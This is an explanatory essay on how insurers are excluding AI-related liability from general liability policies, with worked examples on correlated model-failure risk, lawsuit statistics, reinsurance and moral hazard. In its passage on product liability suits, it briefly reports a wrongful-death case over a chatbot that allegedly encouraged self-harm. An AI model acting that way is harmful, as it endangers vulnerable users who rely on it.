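Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford "1,000 or 10,000 losses" from one mistake by an AI provider. Insurers usually protect themselves by selling to customers in different places and industries. This helps less if those customers all use the same model, because its failures could cross industries and borders, Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

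In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in any year. The losses could be independent, or all the customers could rely on one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing every customer that loss. The average cost is $1 million a year either way, or $1,000 per customer. But the insurer also needs investors' money for bad years, and the investors want a 10% annual return on it.

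| | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 losses | No losses |
| Bad year the insurer prepares for | 20 losses, $2 million | 1,000 losses, $100 million |
| Chance that claims exceed $2 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Investors' money needed | $1 million | $99 million |
| Premium per customer, before expenses | $1,100 | $10,900 |

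The premium is almost ten times higher in the second version, although the average loss is the same. If the insurer prepared for only $2 million of claims in that version, it would be $98 million short when the model failed.

Real AI losses would fall between these extremes, and construction injuries would probably be closer to the independent version. If a popular model gave the wrong bolt size for canopies, an engineer would still have to miss each mistake, and the mistake would have to cause a failure. The failures would happen over several years, so engineers could inspect other canopies after the first few. A fault in software that steers robots is more dangerous to an insurer because it could injure people at many sites on the same day.

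Cyber insurers faced this problem before AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that these insurers' customers share a few operating systems and cloud providers. Many cyber insurers responded by excluding certain catastrophes, such as state-sponsored attacks, and strictly limiting how much coverage they sold, but they continued to cover ordinary data breaches.

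CGL insurers could similarly exclude a model failure that harms many customers at once while still covering a single error, such as a wrong bolt size. CG 40 47 excludes both, which spares insurers from defining a widespread failure. Writing that definition could be difficult. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

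### Unpaid coverage and reinsurers' terms

Insurers also object to covering a risk they never charged for. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. That estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. It covers only AI agents, not a worker's questions to a chatbot. *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that the investment research firm Evercore ISI expected more insurers to exclude generative AI to avoid this silent coverage.

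A contractor's commercial general liability (CGL) premium already pays for accidents caused by careless work. In Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty*, George Harris Hughes, a managing director at a reinsurance broker, calls much of what London insurers describe as AI liability "negligence with an AI label on it". If AI mistakes simply replace human ones, the old premium is still about right.

The old premium could be too high. Suppose an insurer charges enough to pay for 100 accidents a year. Its customers start using AI, which prevents 10 of those accidents and causes 5 new ones, leaving 95. If the insurer adds CG 40 47, it will pay for only 90 accidents while still charging for 100, unless it lowers its premiums. If AI causes more accidents than it prevents, an insurer without the exclusion is undercharging until it raises its premiums. Nobody has the data to tell whether AI prevents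 more accidents than it causes.

Reinsurers could force insurers to exclude AI. Insurers buy reinsurance from other companies to share their largest losses. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million umbrella policies and has reinsurance for everything above $1 million per accident. If the reinsurer stops covering AI and the insurer doesn't, a $5 million AI-related claim will cost the insurer $5 million instead of $1 million. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks reinsurers may restrict or exclude AI risks, according to Reinsurance News, but there is little public evidence that reinsurers have already forced CGL insurers to exclude AI.

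### Would underwriters otherwise refuse the customer?

Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Carrier Management that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A CGL policy that excludes AI is better for a business than no policy.

Lam's argument is convincing for a company whose main product is an AI system that designs beams. An underwriter might accept that company's ordinary office risks but not the risks from the beams. The argument is weaker for a roofer who uses a chatbot to write proposals. Insurers have covered such firms since chatbots became popular, and most of their policies probably still have no AI exclusion. Lam gives a good reason to have the form available for unusual customers, but not to add it to every policy at renewal. His employer, Verisk, supplies the forms, so it benefits when insurers find them useful.

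### What the lawsuit counts show

Insurers and journalists often point to the growth in AI lawsuits. The figures usually come from *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re white paper by Hill and Pocock, written with MIT and Testudo. Testudo, which supplied the lawsuit data, sells insurance against such suits, so it benefits if businesses worry about them.

The number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, including a 137% rise from 2024 to 2025. The total since 2020 passed 700, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). None of the published accounts gives the starting count, but the other figures imply a few dozen cases. If the percentages describe new suits each year, and filings didn't fall in any year, there were roughly 30 to 35 in 2021 and 330 to 375 in 2025. CSIS instead applies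 the 978% to the running total, which would have been about 65 at the end of 2021.

Other counts for 2025 are very different:

| Source | What it counts | Suits in 2025 | Growth from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | US suits related to generative AI | Roughly 330 to 375, estimated from its percentages | 137% |
| Wolfe Research | Consumer AI-related suits against US businesses | About 800 | 140% |
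| J.S. Held | AI disputes in several jurisdictions | About 85, estimated from its 2026 figures | Unclear |

The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) recorded 73 suits in the first half of 2026, which it said was 86% of the total for 2025. The counts probably differ so much because the firms define an AI lawsuit differently. The firms all report that the number is rising, but so is the use of AI, and none of the counts shows whether a given business is more likely to be sued than before.

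#### Whether the suits involve physical harm

In Testudo's data, patent claims made up 11.9% of the suits, copyright claims 11.2%, and "personal injury" claims 10.2%. The "personal injury" claims concern privacy and the misuse of personal data rather than physical injury. Together, the three groups account for a third of the total, and the published accounts don't break down the rest. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, told Carrier Management that most AI litigation had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities.

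CGL insurers wouldn't have paid for many of these suits anyway, such as those over patents, discrimination against employees or losses to shareholders. Others may fall within Coverage B, so the data gives some support for CG 40 48, which excludes generative AI from that coverage only.

It gives much less support for removing Coverage A. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed only 13 product liability suits against AI companies as of November 7, 2025, including seven filed the day before. All 13 were against OpenAI or against Character.AI and Google. One well-known case is *Garcia v. Character AI*, a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged self-harm. A federal court let negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed, and the parties later agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*.

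Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that injury suits were a major category. These suits are serious, and their number has probably grown since the tracker's count. But a suit against a company that makes a chatbot is little evidence of the risk of insuring a builder who uses one.

Construction lawsuits can be filed years after the work and may never mention AI, so the lack of suits is weak evidence that AI is safe on building sites. It does mean that insurers who exclude bodily injury and property damage are acting on concern about future claims rather than a record of past ones.

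In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different kinds of AI liability should be analyzed separately, and that bodily injury and property damage needn't have implications for other kinds. An insurer that followed this approach could exclude AI-related copyright claims and still cover injuries or damage from a collapsed deck.

### Confusion, competition and price

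John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very little claim activity so far and warned that broad AI exclusions could create confusion, according to Saini. His colleague Nick Studer said one reason is that where AI is only a new form of an existing risk, it would be "impossible to unbundle" it from the other causes of a loss. The canopy case has this problem, because the AI's wrong bolt size and the engineer's careless approval both contributed to the loss.

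Marsh makes money by finding coverage for businesses, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions. Insurers can also argue that a policy that never mentions AI still leaves room for dispute. For contractors, though, a policy with CG 40 47 usually leaves more room for dispute than one that doesn't mention AI.

CSIS suggests that regulators set a deadline for insurers to state whether each line of insurance covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyber risk, beginning in July 2019. Clear statements would help customers find gaps in their coverage before an accident, though they wouldn't make the causes of a collapse easier to separate.

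Competition may limit the exclusions more than criticism does. Howden Re says a "softening" market, in which insurers compete harder for customers, has slowed adoption of the exclusions in the United States. Howden Re has seen most of the movement toward them in surplus lines.

Competition can also discourage insurers from covering AI. If most insurers exclude it, contractors that rely on it heavily will move to the few that don't. Those insurers would then have riskier customers than they expected, a problem economists call adverse selection, and might have to raise their prices or add the exclusion themselves.

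Insurers could instead cover AI and charge for it. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for coverage that expressly included generative AI, though people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay. For a contractor with a $10,000 premium, 10% would be $1,000. If 2,200 contractors paid that amount, the extra premium would cover one loss a year like the canopy, where CG 40 47 and its umbrella equivalent removed $2.2 million of coverage. Whether that is enough depends on how often AI causes such losses, which nobody knows.

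Insurers don't need precise data to start covering AI risks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to base AI premiums on crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do, and think this may be enough to keep them solvent. But a contractor that checks every AI calculation might then pay the same premium as one that checks none.

### The next exclusions

ISO may soon add more AI exclusions. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, but it says in one place that ISO was drafting them and in another that Verisk was only considering them. For a contractor, these exclusions might matter most for software that can order materials or change a schedule without human approval.

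Howden Re describes January 1, 2027 as a "natural pivot point", when it expects a growing number of insurers to start excluding generative AI and AI agents from general liability policies. It also expects US insurers to start pricing AI risk more actively around then. Both could happen, since an insurer might exclude AI for its riskiest customers and charge others more.

### Would exclusions slow the use of AI?

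CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of American AI use and are "regulating by withdrawal". In the past, insurers often told customers what to do to get coverage. For example, fire insurers founded the association whose codes still influence how Americans build. CSIS says many insurers are now preparing to refuse AI coverage instead of setting conditions for it. It concludes that AI adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if exclusions become normal.

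That conclusion is a prediction, and the paper's main comparison is a poor fit for most small firms. CSIS begins with oil tankers that couldn't unload Iranian oil in 2012 because ports require insurance and sanctions had cut theirs off. Nobody checks a contractor's insurance before the contractor uses a chatbot, and a contractor with CG 40 47 keeps the rest of its CGL coverage and can keep working. Exclusions would act more like the tanker sanctions if project owners started refusing bids from contractors whose policies include them.

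There is little direct evidence yet. Generative AI use among construction workers rose in the year to mid-2026, while insurers were filing their exclusions. But few policies seem to have had an exclusion by then, and many business owners wouldn't have noticed one, so the increase hardly tests the prediction.

Insurers aren't withdrawing from all AI risk. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found a mixture of express coverage, silence and exclusion. Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, and describe cyber insurance as a $16.6 billion US business.

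CSIS replies that its proposals would bring this market about years sooner. They include a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers estimate how often losses occur, and licensed organizations that would check how businesses use AI. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed organizations, funded the CSIS paper, which is a reason to compare the idea with other proposals. Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect far less from insurance, also want regulators to require companies to report AI harms.

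### Would businesses use AI more carefully?

A business that has to pay for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them. Insurance can weaken this incentive because the insurer pays instead, an effect economists call moral hazard. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, predicts that exclusions may slow AI adoption at first but will push companies toward testing, human control and clearer safety standards.

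But a firm with little money may not respond as Riedenstein hopes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such a firm "judgment-proof" because it can't pay more than it owns, which gives it less reason to prevent a very large loss. He cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. One of them, on oil and gas drilling, also found that requiring insurance could improve outcomes.

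In a hypothetical example, an independent engineer checks all of a contractor's AI drawings for $5,000 a year, which lowers the annual chance of a $2.2 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The check prevents an average of $11,000 in losses each year, more than double its cost.

| Contractor | Average yearly saving from the check | Does the check pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI coverage, $5 million in assets | $11,000 | Yes |
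| No AI coverage, $300,000 in assets | $1,500 | No |
| Full coverage, same premium with or without the check | $0 | No |
| Full coverage, premium falls by the full value of the check | $11,000 | Yes |

An exclusion makes the richer contractor more careful than flat-rate insurance would. It improves the smaller contractor's incentive only slightly, because that contractor can lose at most $300,000. The best result for a small firm comes when an insurer rewards the check. The example leaves out other reasons for care, such as a contractor's reputation and concern for other people, and assumes that the contractor knows about the exclusion.

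Cyber insurance is the main evidence on whether AI insurers would reward good practice, and researchers disagree about it. Riedenstein credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required it, but say insurers relied on questionnaires and rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did little to improve security and that AI insurance is unlikely to do better.

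Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance is evidence about the past, but what they say about AI is a prediction. The check may also be easier to verify on a building job, because an insurer can ask for a drawing signed by an engineer. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff for LawAI, Trout left open whether insurers would reduce harm or merely shield their customers from liability. He works for AIUC, which has an interest in the conclusion that insurers would reduce harm.

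Trout doesn't expect insurance to improve safety automatically. His paper is mainly about catastrophes caused by the leading AI developers, and he finds that insurers would need a carefully designed legal mandate to improve safety there as much as they could. He sees less potential for insurance to reduce small accidents that harm a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. A shopper under a canopy can't do that, because she didn't choose the contractor.

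### Who would pay the injured?

Liability insurance also protects the people a business harms. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of accidents and other civil wrongs. Suppose the canopy contractor has $300,000 in assets and no coverage because of CG 40 47 and the equivalent umbrella exclusion. If it spends $200,000 on its legal defense, it will have only $100,000 left for the $2 million in damages, or 5% of what it owes. Without the exclusions, the insurers would have paid the whole amount.

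The shopper might recover more from the engineer or the shopping center's owner. She could also sue the AI's developer, but it might be difficult to prove fault. According to Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many legal scholars think the way AI reaches its answers is too opaque for most victims to prove negligence or a defect. The usual remedy in legal theory is to hold AI companies liable without proof of fault and rely on their insurance to pay victims. That also depends on insurers being willing to cover AI.

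The contractor would probably recover very little from the AI company. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers offer similar terms. A contractor that paid $30 a month for a chatbot could recover at most $360 under such a limit. The shopper never agreed to those terms, so they shouldn't limit her own claim.
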